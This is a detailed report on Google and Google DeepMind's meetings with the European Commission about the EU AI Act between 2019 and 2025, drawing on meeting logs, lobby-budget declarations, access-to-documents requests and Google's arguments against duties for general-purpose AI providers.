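# Google and Google DeepMind's high-level meetings with the European Commission on AI regulation, 2019–2025

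## How the Commission logs lobby meetings, and what Google declares that it spends

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Based on risk, the Act bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy obligations on some others, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves most alone. Some obligations apply to a system's provider, the company that develops it, and others to its deployer, the organisation that uses it. A separate set applies to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which people can use for many different tasks. Google makes such models, the Gemini family, largely through its laboratory Google DeepMind, so it has a large stake in the Act's wording. From 2019 to 2025, its representatives met commissioners and their staff to discuss AI rules.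 Most of what outsiders know about those talks comes from the Commission's meeting log and from minutes that it published or released.

A lobbyist who loses an argument at one stage of an EU law can bring it back to the Commission at the next, because the Commission is involved throughout. Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law, so until it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a company that wanted a definition changed had only the Commission to persuade. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the proposal and adopt it. The Commission also takes part in the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which the three institutions settle the text. Once the law exists, the Commission writes guidelines on it and enforces the duties for GPAI models. It also convened the experts who wrote the Code of Practice, the voluntary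 document of July 2025 that providers of those models can use to show that they comply. The Commission can later propose changes to the law, as it did in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

### How a meeting enters the record

Since 1 December 2014, commissioners, members of their cabinets (their personal political staff) and the directors-general who run the departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. These are the "high-level meetings" that most counts refer to. They involve roughly the top one per cent of officials, according to the news site The Register (2015), and officials below that level do much of the detailed drafting.

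A log entry gives the date and place of the meeting, the commissioner or cabinet member, the organisation and a line on the subject. If the subject is only "artificial intelligence", the entry shows that the company attended and roughly why, but not what Google asked for.

In 2024 the Commission replaced its 2014 rules with two decisions that apply from 1 January 2025. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) covers commissioners and cabinets, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) puts the same duties on all managers down to head of unit. The change added 1,100 people to the roughly 400 who already had to publish their meetings, according to a count by the Green MEP Daniel Freund, reported in Bion's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules* for the news service Agence Europe. All of them must now also take minutes that record the main points raised, the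 positions expressed and any conclusions, and put them online within two weeks. The minutes are probably the more useful change for finding out what Google argued.

Neither decision covers spontaneous encounters, social occasions or meetings that form part of an administrative procedure. The last exclusion would cover much of Google's contact with the Commission's competition officials. The decisions also exempt meetings at which a company submits facts, data or expertise at the Commission's specific request. This exemption could matter for AI, because officials often need technical information from the companies they regulate. Exempt meetings leave no entry, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how often anyone relies on the exemption.

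To get minutes from before 2025, or emails, letters and briefing notes of any date, a person has to file an access-to-documents request under Regulation 1049/2001. Anyone who lives in the EU can file one. The department registers the request and has 15 working days to answer, which it may be able to extend by another 15. If it refuses or heavily redacts the documents, the requester can file a "confirmatory application", which obliges the Commission to review the decision. After that, the requester can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise the Commission but not compel it to act, or go to the EU's General Court.

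Requests for documents about these meetings have had mixed results, even for meetings a few days apart. On AskTheEU, a website where people file such requests in public, Duffy asked for every note, email and briefing on Commissioner Věra Jourová's meeting with Google, and the request succeeded (*Věra Jourová meeting with Google 2023-05-29*). Another AskTheEU request, about Commissioner Thierry Breton and two of his cabinet members, succeeded only in part (*Google meeting 2023-05-24*). Bank (2025) obtained the minutes of Commissioner Sefcovic's meeting with the company and a list of the documents the trade department had identified (*Commissioner Sefcovic's meeting with Google on 2025-01-30*). Responses can also be delayed. Hoedeman (2025) filed a request on 26 May (*Tech industry lobby meetings with the cabinet of Commissioner McGrath*), and in mid-July the Commission was still apologising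 that its internal discussions had taken longer than expected.

### Where Google DeepMind appears

Google is listed in the Transparency Register, the EU's list of organisations that lobby its institutions, as "Google Ireland Limited and its affiliates", number 03181945560-59. Google DeepMind seems to have no separate entry, and "affiliates" is broad enough to include it. Other corporate documents weakly support this reading. DeepMind Technologies Limited still exists as a British company under DeepMind Holdings Limited, according to Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. But DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* names Google LLC, the American company, as the party to Google DeepMind's agreement with the British technology ministry.

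The Commission's log names organisations, not people, so it can't provide a reliable separate count of DeepMind's meetings. The Commission explained this policy after a dispute unrelated to Google. In September 2024 someone requested the papers of a meeting between a commissioner's cabinet and the Tony Blair Institute, and the Commission released them without the names of the institute's staff. The Ombudsman suggested that the Commission at least ask lobbyists whether they objected to being named. The Commission declined, replying that the log and minutes name the registered organisation and that whatever a representative says counts as the organisation's view. If Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, met a commissioner, the entry would name Google, so a search for "DeepMind" that finds nothing doesn't show how often its staff attended meetings. The Commission still considers each request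 for names in minutes from before 2025 separately, so older documents may occasionally show who attended.

### What Google declares

The institutions call the Transparency Register mandatory and its critics call it voluntary. Both are partly right, because no law obliges a company to sign up, but unless it does, its lobbyists cannot meet a commissioner or, since January 2025, a head of unit. The extension to heads of unit evidently led to more registrations. There were 4,112 new ones in 2025, compared with hundreds a year for most of the past decade, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear*.

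A company's entry includes its declared lobby budget, the amount it says it spends each year on influencing the EU. The official site does not keep past declarations in a form that can be compared over time, so nearly every published time series draws on LobbyFacts, a database with copies of the register since 2012. Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne run the database. Both groups campaign as well as do research. Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) gives its press contact's title as "researcher and campaigner", and Euronews (2025) reported that both groups want a legally binding register with sanctions. They also want "firewalls" between officials and the technology industry. Their campaigning matters less for the budget figures, which are copied from the companies' filings, than for the conclusions the groups draw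 from them.

Google joined the register in March 2011, four months after the Commission opened its first antitrust case against the company, according to Cann's LobbyFacts article *Google* (2017). Its declaration for 2014 listed the equivalent of nine full-time lobbyists and was covered in The Register's *Google officially doubles EU lobbying* (2015). Transparency International EU's *The Über-Lobbyists* (2017) put Google and Microsoft level. By 2020 Google declared a larger sum than any other company in Brussels, as Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues found in *Deep Pockets, Open Doors* (2021), and it still led the technology companies in the June 2021 figures reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft Top EU Lobbying Spending*. The declared sum then fell. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory's October 2025 ranking, covered in AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever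 lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*, put Google at €4.5 million. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the same two groups, reports a rise of €1 million in a year.

| Date | Google's declared lobby budget | Source |
|---|---|---|
| For 2011 | €600,000–700,000 | Cann |
| For 2012 | €1 million–1.25 million | Cann |
| For 2014 | €3.5 million–4 million | The Register |
| For 2015 | €4.25 million–4.5 million | Cann |
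| In the register, May 2017 | €4.25 million or more | Transparency International EU |
| In the register, 2020 | €5.75 million or more | Kergueno and colleagues |
| In the register, June 2021 | €5.75 million | Asharq Al-Awsat |
| In the register, October 2025 | €4.5 million | AppleInsider |
| In the register, May 2026 | €1 million more than in May 2025, so probably about €5.5 million | LobbyControl |

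The last figure is inferred, because the league gives Google's increase but not its total. The league also lists increases of €2 million for Amazon and €1 million for Apple. Adding these to the two companies' October 2025 totals gives exactly their 2026 totals, so the same calculation should hold for Google.

Cann wrote that Google's declared spending increased by 700 per cent between 2011 and 2015, but it rose from €600,000 to €4.25 million, which is about seven times as much and so an increase of about 600 per cent. Kergueno and colleagues give an increase of 360 per cent since December 2014, to €5.75 million. That implies a starting point of €1.25 million, presumably from an older declaration that was still in the register that month. Measured from what Google declared for 2014 itself, the increase is about 64 per cent.

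Set beside the other four big American companies, Google has gone from first place to last. The sums below are in millions of euros.

| Company | Asharq Al-Awsat, June 2021 | AppleInsider, October 2025 | LobbyControl, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.75 | 4.5 | about 5.5 |
| Meta (Facebook) | 5.5 | 10 | 10 or more |
| Microsoft | 5.25 | 7 | 7 |
| Apple | 3.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Amazon | 2.75 | 7 | 9 |

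The October 2025 column adds up to €35.5 million, which agrees with the "more than" €35 million given for the five companies in *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations. Google's figure may have dipped because it lobbied less or because it changed how it calculates its spending, and one figure a year isn't enough to tell which. The claim that technology companies' lobbying budgets keep growing fits Amazon and Meta much better than Google in these years.

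The digital industry as a whole increased its declared lobby spending from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), which took the figures from the two campaign groups. Google's €4.5 million was about three per cent of the 2025 total. The 2026 league table gives a lower total for technology, €73 million, only because it leaves out everyone who declares less than €1 million.

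### How many meetings

*Lobby meetings with EU policy-makers dominated by corporate interests* (Freund, 2015) counted 4,318 meetings in the log's first half-year, to June 2015, and listed Google among the most active lobbyists, which had 25 to 29 meetings each. Cann put Google's total at 120 by 12 December 2016, second only to the employers' federation BusinessEurope, with 140. By May 2017, Transparency International EU had counted 142 Google meetings, or about five a month. Microsoft declared the same budget but had 72, so declared spending alone was a poor guide to how many meetings a company got.

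Few of those 142 meetings can have been about AI rules, which the Commission had barely begun to consider. Google was then fighting three antitrust cases, and the Commission was working on the digital single market, its programme of online trade and copyright laws. A cumulative total includes those earlier meetings, so a large total in 2025 is weak evidence of many meetings about the AI Act. Since January 2025, the meetings of directors and heads of unit have also been public, and Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* includes them in its count. A company's total can therefore rise even if its lobbyists attend no more meetings than before.

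The log also excludes meetings with members of the European Parliament. Kergueno and colleagues found 50 published meetings between Google and members from July 2019 to February 2020, more than Facebook, Microsoft, Apple or Amazon had. AI was already among the main subjects that the five companies raised with members. Only 48 per cent of members had published any meetings, so the true number was presumably higher.

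### How far to trust the sums

Companies declare their lobbying spending as a range, and most studies use its lower end. Google's range covers everything it lobbies the EU about. Google's *Transparency in Europe* lists AI alongside competition, copyright, privacy, trade and several other subjects, and outsiders cannot tell what share of the spending goes to AI. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reported that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025 by the campaign groups' count, but that count cannot be converted into euros. The spending figures are also old by the time they are read, because companies must update their entries only once a year, on no fixed date, and they report a past year's spending.

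Google's declared total may leave out some costs. The news site The Register pointed out that Google's declaration for 2014 excluded money spent on ongoing disputes. Ties to allied organisations can also be declared inconsistently. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Digital Lobby* (2020) describes how Google's entry disclosed that it belonged to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, while the think tank's own entry didn't mention Google. Google's *Government Relations and Interest Representation Requirements* (2023) obliges the consultants it hires for EU lobbying to be in the EU lobby register, and requires consultancies to report their fees to Google every quarter, so Google must know at least part of its spending far more exactly than the public does.

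The register's staff check entries but cannot fine anyone. Of 4,559 checks in 2019, only 53.6 per cent found a satisfactory entry, according to Kergueno and colleagues. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about a batch of suspicious declarations, and the resulting investigation led to changes worth €47.7 million. Most of these changes lowered the declared total. Companies cut €23.1 million from inflated entries, and another €22.2 million went when entries disappeared from the register. Additions came to €2.45 million, about five per cent of the changes, after the staff found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported. The 2026 league names two of the nine, the food company Nestlé (€850,000) and the fertiliser maker Yara (€600,000). It does not name Google among the corrected entries, which is mildly reassuring about Google's figure but does not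 verify it.

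## 2019–2022: Google's case against duties for general-purpose AI

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, visited Brussels in January 2020 to talk about AI, a month before the Commission published its first plans for regulating it. Pichai said that month that "AI is too important not to regulate", a line Google still quoted on its page about European lobbying in November 2024. Drozdiak (2020) reported the visit for Bloomberg in *'A.I. needs to be regulated'*.

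According to Petitjean's *Industry giants make their voices heard*, Pichai met Commission vice-presidents Frans Timmermans and Margrethe Vestager and asked for "proportionate" rules. He also supported a moratorium on facial recognition, which probably had little effect on Google because, as he said, the company did not sell the technology. On 20 January the CCIA, a trade association that includes Google, wrote to three commissioners to oppose "horizontal" regulation of AI, meaning one law for all sectors. The AI Act became that kind of law. Pichai therefore revealed little about which rules Google would accept.

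### The expert group and the Commission's draft

By then Google had already been advising the Commission for more than a year. In June 2018 the Commission set up a high-level expert group on AI that included a Google representative. The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019 and policy recommendations two months later. The first draft of the AI Act drew heavily on the group's advice, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, a February 2023 study by Camille Schyns.

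Estimates of industry's share of the group differ. Schyns counts nearly half of 52 experts as business representatives, while SOMO counts 37 of 56 members as part of the technology industry. A few changes of membership can't explain so large a difference, so the two probably classified some members differently. Schyns adds that nine of the academics and civil society members had funding ties to large technology companies. One of them, Andrea Renda, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe, and another, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, joined a short-lived Google advisory council. Both said they saw no conflict of interest.

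The evidence that Google changed the group's text is thinner. Google's representative reportedly proposed copying a phrase from the company's ethics guidelines into the recommendations. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that "red lines", uses of AI that the group would have declared unacceptable, had disappeared from the text, but Schyns does not trace their removal to Google. In a Brussels speech, Pichai welcomed the finished guidelines and said they had a lot in common with Google's principles. The similarity could reflect Google's influence, or just that most companies and governments were writing similar principles at the time.

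The Commission's February 2020 White Paper set out five options for regulation. Google applauded the plans to build a European AI "ecosystem" in *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*. Schyns reports that Google, Microsoft and Facebook argued in private meetings that their corporate principles showed they could carry out "robust self-assessment" of high-risk systems. The debate at this stage was about who should check risky systems, and it hardly touched on general-purpose AI.

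The April 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not cover general-purpose AI. Its heavy duties applied only to high-risk uses and included a "conformity assessment", a check against the Act's requirements before a system went on sale. The Commission did not define general-purpose systems because "only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Google later used much the same reasoning to argue against duties for general-purpose AI.

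### From the French proposal to Google's paper

General-purpose AI first appeared in a Council compromise text in November 2021. The French government, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, then proposed duties for providers of such systems. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that member states discussed the text on 17 May 2022, and that its definition of general-purpose AI included open-source software. The duties were lighter than those for high-risk systems, and providers would have checked their own compliance through "internal control". The Commission now supported including general-purpose AI in the Act, but member states were split, and some wanted to exclude it altogether.

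Google had already objected in public in April 2022, when Marian Croak, its vice-president in charge of responsible AI, spoke at a Politico conference that Google sponsored. Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, was also on the programme. Croak said the Act needed to distinguish better between the responsibilities of "users, deployers and providers". Schyns understands her to mean that only companies that adapt a general model for a specific task should have to comply.

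In private, Google was blunter. It told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers" and that it feared Parliament and the Council would add too many criteria for judging risk. The Commission pointed out that a provider could avoid the duties by stating that its system "cannot be used for high-risk". Schyns treats this as a possible loophole, but according to the minutes, the option worried Google. The likely reason is that a company that made such a statement would have to turn away customers in recruitment, education and other high-risk fields.

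On 11 July 2022 Google sent the Commission its full argument in a paper titled "Feedback on general purpose AI systems". Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". This followed from the draft Act, under which risk depended on a system's intended purpose. A model that can translate a menu or rank job applicants has no single purpose. Google also wrote that the Act's rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for such systems. Microsoft explained why in an open letter that autumn, saying that a tool's maker cannot meet requirements written for a particular use without knowing what the tool is for.

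The first step shows that a general-purpose model doesn't belong in the high-risk category. That doesn't mean its provider should have no duties, and the French text had not proposed the full high-risk duties. The argument therefore rests mainly on the second step, and whether that step is right depends on the duty.

Those who wanted duties for providers pointed to the limits on what companies further down the chain can know and afford. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, warned in a November 2022 brief that the proposals could shift the burden of compliance from the original providers of general-purpose systems to the small companies that adapt them. It added that the problem went well beyond famous models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Cloud services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft already offered many pre-trained models, such as ones that detect objects in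 images, often with no stated purpose. A customer who builds on one of these models can test its outputs, but only the provider knows what data it was trained on and how, so only the provider can document it fully or correct a fault at its source.

### A recruitment tool as an example

Suppose that a small software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants, using a general-purpose model from Google, and sells the tool to employers. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so somebody has to meet the high-risk duties. The software company is the provider of the finished tool and the employer is its deployer. Google is the provider of the model underneath. (In the lobbying of 2022, people sometimes called the company in the middle a "deployer" too, which makes the dispute harder to follow.)

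| Duty | Google's view | The opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data for bias | Software company | Google for the model's training data; software company for any CVs that it adds |
| Document how the system works | Software company | Google for the model; software company for the tool |
| Test accuracy | Software company | Google for the model in general; software company for the ranking of applicants |
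| Let a person oversee the decisions | Software company designs this and the employer does it | The same |
| Assess conformity before sale | Software company | Google for the model; software company for the tool |

The software company has work to do under both views. What they disagree about is whether Google has any.

A hiring tool built on Google's model might mark down applicants with career gaps, which would disadvantage women who have taken time off to raise children. The software company that makes the tool is best placed to discover this, because it knows that the tool ranks applicants and can compare the results for men and women. Google could hardly have run that test for every task its model might one day perform. This is the strongest argument for Google's view. A similar argument applies to human oversight, because Google cannot decide when a recruiter at another company should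 review a rejection.

But if the bias comes from the model's training data, the software company can only work around it, since it can't inspect the data or retrain the model. Other companies using the same model may each have to find the same fault. Google's claim of impossibility is weakest here, because Google can describe the data it used and the tests it ran without knowing what every customer will do.

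In 2022, political groups in Parliament tabled amendments that differed on which duties the original provider of a general-purpose system should have. The conservative ECR group came closest to Google's position, proposing that such systems should not fall under the Act merely for being general-purpose. The liberal Renew group would have made the original provider answer for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Schyns notes that Renew's justification, which concerned the roles of different companies in the chain, resembled the industry's, but the amendment would still have given Google some duties. The centre-right EPP proposed the same duties plus risk management, data governance and transparency. The last two were among the three areas in which Google told the Commission that compliance would be "difficult or impossible". The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with indeterminate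 uses as high-risk, so Google would have had to meet the full set of duties for its model before anyone built a recruitment tool on it.

Each side also claimed to speak for small companies. In September 2022 BSA, a software industry association that Microsoft created, circulated a letter against the general-purpose proposals, saying they would burden developers "large and small". Sebastiano Toffaletti, who runs the European Digital SME Alliance, said large technology companies had asked some small firms in his network to sign it. He had advised them not to, because he saw no benefit for them. Allied for Startups, which counts Google among its sponsors, did sign, and replied to Schyns that many European start-ups would face the duties too. That is true of start-ups that make general models, but the software company in the example would gain from a better-documented model.

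### Which meetings were about AI

Pichai returned to Brussels on 30 March 2022 and met President Ursula von der Leyen. According to minutes quoted by Schyns, the transatlantic relationship on responsible AI was "even more important since [Russian] aggression against [Ukraine]". On behalf of the NGO Global Witness, Palstra obtained the Commission's short notes of the meeting and a thank-you letter (*Access to documents request*, 2022). Holder obtained the same notes in a larger release (*Meeting between Google and President von der Leyen*, 2022).

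Schyns reads this as part of an American message that Europe should not let fear of AI's risks hold back its development. The quoted line doesn't fully support that reading, since it doesn't mention the AI Act or ask for changes to it. The meeting also took place seven weeks before member states discussed the French text. It shows that Google's chief executive could raise AI with the Commission's president, but is poor evidence of lobbying on general-purpose AI.

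Vestager met Google the same day. Reuters' *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai to meet EU antitrust chief March 30* (2022) gave the subject as "competition and digital issues". A second request by Palstra, about two members of Vestager's cabinet, produced both a report of the meeting and the briefings that officials had prepared. The briefings' titles mention data protection, the Data Act, the Digital Services Act and liability for products and AI, but not the AI Act. By contrast, officials wrote a briefing titled "AI" for a Microsoft meeting that May, according to the file list in Holder's release. Officials evidently did not expect the AI Act to be Google's main subject in March.

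With these included, press reports and released documents connect four meetings to AI and give at least a rough date for each.

| Date | Commission side | Subject | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Timmermans and Vestager | Proportionate AI rules; facial recognition | Press report by Petitjean |
| 30 March 2022 | President von der Leyen | Responsible AI and transatlantic relations, among other things | Short notes released to Palstra and Holder |
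| 30 March 2022 | Vestager | Competition and digital issues, with a briefing on AI liability | Report released to Palstra and Holder |
| After the French proposal of 2022 | Not named | Duties for GPAI providers | Minutes quoted by Schyns |

The true number is almost certainly higher, because several other meetings have suggestive dates but no stated subject. Duffy, who files requests for LobbyControl, found three of them this way. In February 2021, two months before the proposal, a member of von der Leyen's cabinet held a video call with Google's vice-president Karan Bhatia. Commissioner Thierry Breton, who presented the proposal with Vestager, met Google on 28 June 2022, less than two weeks before the date of Google's paper. Roberto Viola, the director-general whose department oversaw the drafting, met the company that September. Any of these meetings could have been about AI, but they could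 equally have been about the Digital Services Act, which was also a major concern for Google in those years.

It would be risky to infer a meeting's subject from its date. Duffy (2024), in *Meeting with Google 2022-11-15*, asked for the papers of a meeting held three weeks before the Council settled its position on the AI Act, and the Commission's climate department replied. Holder, in *Meetings between Google and the commission regarding the Digital Services Act*, asked about a March 2022 meeting with Vestager's cabinet that concerned the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

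### Did lobbying postpone the question?

On 6 December 2022 the Council adopted its common position on the AI Act, which did not exempt general-purpose AI but left the duties for it undecided. The Commission would first have to carry out an impact assessment and a consultation, and then adapt the rules through an "implementing act", a secondary measure that a law empowers it to adopt. Schyns estimated the delay at a year and a half or more.

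Corporate Europe Observatory concluded on its website that "the lobby blitz generated the desired results". In the full study, Schyns writes more cautiously that the lobbying "certainly appears" to have worked, although the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish how. She used documents released by the Commission and, through Sweden's representation in Brussels, by the Council, as well as about a dozen interviews with insiders and experts. These sources are good evidence of what Google wanted and told the Commission, but much weaker evidence of what influenced the member states, since national diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists.

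Schyns also had data on the European Parliament, which the transparency project Parltrack collected on 16 January 2023. Members had recorded 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists. Google had the most, with 28 (just under three per cent), followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. Companies and trade associations together had 56 per cent of the meetings.

These counts probably miss many meetings. Only the members responsible for a law had to report theirs, assistants did not have to report any, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported none on AI. The counts may also include meetings that had little to do with the Act, because they cover any that mentioned AI or Parliament's special committee on it. Google's lead over Microsoft is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in activity. But the counts concern Parliament, so they can't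 explain a decision by the Council.

*Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's dissertation, draws on anonymous interviews with seven national representatives who had worked on the Act in the Council. One described the postponement as a compromise heavily influenced by lobbying. Others agreed that the companies had swayed the discussion, but said that they did not get everything they wanted. Google made a poor impression on some of the representatives. One called its methods "aggressive" and described repeated calls, some to private telephone numbers.

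The interviewees disagreed about why the negotiations had taken so long. Two blamed the volume of lobbying, but others mainly blamed the difficulty of the subject, including the representative who had linked the compromise on general-purpose AI to lobbying. The dissertation does not independently test whether lobbying had influence, because Padeiro writes that it "assumes the existence and influence of lobbying". It also refers to "delegated acts" where Schyns describes an implementing act. These acts follow different procedures, so the dissertation is imprecise about the provision in dispute.

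There are other plausible causes. Some member states opposed covering general-purpose AI in May 2022, two months before Google's paper, though companies may have lobbied them earlier. The Commission itself had seen no need for a definition in 2021. In September 2022 the American government warned the Czech presidency in an informal paper that the duties would be burdensome and "in some cases impossible" for providers to meet. The wording is close to both Google's and Microsoft's, so even if the American paper changed minds, it would be hard to say whose lobbying was responsible.

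Lobbying by the large technology companies probably helped cause the postponement, judging by what several negotiators told Padeiro. The evidence doesn't separate Google's influence from that of the other companies, and Google got less than it had asked for. Schyns expected the delay to last and thought the trilogues were highly unlikely to produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI. The trilogues began in mid-2023, and the resulting Act did include duties for providers of general-purpose AI models.

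## 2023 to mid-2024: meetings during the dispute over foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council postponed its decision on general-purpose AI. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so its members were the first to write rules with the new chatbots in mind. In March 2023 Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, his co-lead on the Act, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss of the EPP replied that this would label many activities as high-risk that were not risky at all.

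The position Parliament adopted in June was narrower. It dropped the high-risk label and created separate duties for "foundation models", a term from a Stanford University paper for models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Providers would have had to show the authorities how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard, would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Google had practical reasons to worry about these requirements, because a second Stanford study, cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), found that the leading providers largely failed to meet them.

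In the trilogues that followed, the negotiators considered a stricter tier for "very capable" foundation models, with independent audits. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they proposed that providers follow codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue. The institutions reached a deal on the night of 8 December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

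### Google's confirmed meetings on AI

Pichai came to Brussels on 24 May 2023, three weeks before Parliament's vote. He and Commissioner Breton announced that they would work on an "AI Pact", a set of voluntary commitments for AI developers until the Act applied. Liboreiro (2023) reported in the Euronews article *'We can't afford to wait'* that the details were still unclear, and that Breton spoke to members of Parliament afterwards about labelling AI systems. Vestager also met Pichai to discuss AI. She wrote on Twitter that the EU needed the Act as soon as possible and a voluntary agreement in the meantime, according to the news site PYMNTS.

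Pichai met three commissioners in one day, according to *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an opinion article in Social Europe by Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory. Vranken does not name them. Two were presumably Breton and Vestager, but the third is uncertain. Vice-President Jourová also met Google that month, but five days later, on 29 May, according to the request for her papers.

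| Date | Commission side | Google side | Evidence that they discussed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2023 | Breton, with Maurits-Jan Prinz and Eleonora Ocello of his cabinet | Pichai | Breton's statement on the AI Pact |
| May 2023, same visit | Vestager | Pichai | Vestager's message on Twitter |
| 4 October 2023 | Prinz and Ocello | Not named | Title of the Commission's report of the meeting |

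Neither Demis Hassabis nor anyone else from Google DeepMind appears in these records. The log lists only organisations, so this is weak evidence that they did not attend.

### The file on 4 October 2023

The meeting of 4 October came at a useful time for Google, during the trilogues and before the press reported the planned tier for very capable models on 17 October. In *2023-10-04 Google Meeting*, Lisanne van Vucht requested every document about the meeting on behalf of the news outlet Follow the Money. She identified the meeting by its date, the company and the two cabinet members, details found in a log entry.

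| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2024 | Van Vucht files the request, and the Commission registers it as case 2024/7040 |
| 21 January 2025 | First deadline; the Commission extends it because it has to consult other departments |
| 11 February 2025 | Second deadline; the Commission misses it and promises a reply as soon as possible |
| After 11 February 2025 | The Commission sends a reply letter, a report of the meeting and a list of the documents it identified |

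Officials write a "back-to-office" report after a meeting. The title of this one gives the subjects as the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. The title confirms that Google discussed the AI Act with Breton's staff during the trilogues, but it doesn't show how they divided their time between the two laws or whether foundation models came up.

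AskTheEU marks the request "partially successful", but requesters choose this label themselves, so it is only weak evidence that the Commission withheld something. Two people asked for the papers of Breton's May meeting with Pichai, and both received files with the same titles: a briefing, a report, and an email and letter that Google sent on 5 June. *Documents related to 24.05.2023 meeting with Google* (Henning, 2023) is labelled "successful", while van Vucht's AskTheEU request for the same papers is labelled "partially successful". The October release contains no briefing and no letter from Google, either because nobody wrote any or because the Commission withheld them.

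The delay probably matters more than any redaction. Van Vucht waited at least 55 days, by which time 14 months had passed since the negotiators settled the text. Henning had asked within a month of the May meeting, but the Commission also missed his second deadline, 28 July 2023. Anyone who wanted to use such papers to argue about the law while it was still being negotiated had to request them almost at once.

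### Meetings with no confirmed link to AI

Jourová and her cabinet met Google often in 2023. Duffy obtained documents on Jourová's meeting of 29 May. Jourová met the company again on 5 October (van Vucht, 2024, *Meeting Google 2023-10-05*), the day after Breton's staff did, and on 25 October (Schenk, *2023-10-25 Meeting with Google and Jourová*). Members of her cabinet met Google on 27 June, 26 September and 25 October. *2023-06-27 Cabinet member of Věra Jourová meeting with Google* (Duffy, 2024) names three of the cabinet members at the June meeting.

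Nothing in the correspondence on these requests connects the meetings to AI. Jourová was responsible for values and transparency and led the Commission's work with online platforms on disinformation, so Google had other reasons to see her. They may well have discussed chatbots, which can produce disinformation, but that would not mean the meetings were about obligations for foundation models.

The 2024 files add even less. On 9 April a member of the cabinet of Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, met Google, according to LobbyControl's request *2024-04-09 Google Meeting* (2024). The minutes released for another of its requests, *2024-05-23 Google Meeting*, have a title that refers to a meeting between Commissioner Šefčovič and "business leaders". LobbyControl's page on AskTheEU, *Lobby Control*, lists further requests about Google meetings on 9 October, 28 November and 4 December 2023,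 and on 16 February and 3, 8 and 12 April 2024, again with no subject. The meetings on 28 November and 4 December took place during the tensest weeks of the negotiation, so they are the most promising for further research. Parliament had approved the final text by April 2024, so a meeting about AI that month would more likely have concerned how to apply the Act.

### "Byte by byte" and its percentages

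In a study published in November 2023, about two weeks before the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that commissioners and other senior officials had held that year. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten, more than any other organisation.

Members of Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most. The study doesn't give Google's total for Parliament, but it records four Google meetings there in March, the busiest month. Industry's share of meetings was 86.6 per cent for the Commission and 66.8 per cent for Parliament, which Corporate Europe Observatory's press release rounds down to 86 and 66.

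The study explains its method for Parliament but not for the Commission. For Parliament, it used data that Parltrack collected on 12 October 2023 and counted a meeting as one on AI if its title or "related" field mentioned AI in any language. The researchers then sorted the lobbyists into categories using public information. For the Commission, it's unclear whether a meeting on both the AI Act and another law counted, or whether two log entries for one conversation counted twice. Schenk's requests show how this could affect the count. One concerns Jourová's meeting with Google on 25 October. *2023-10-25 Meeting with Google* (Schenk, 2024) concerns a meeting of two of her cabinet members on the same day, which may or may not have been the same meeting.

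Press reports and released files confirm a link to AI for only three of Google's meetings in 2023, while the study lists ten. This doesn't rule out the higher number, because the researchers worked from the log itself and most of the files don't show a subject, but outsiders can't easily check it.

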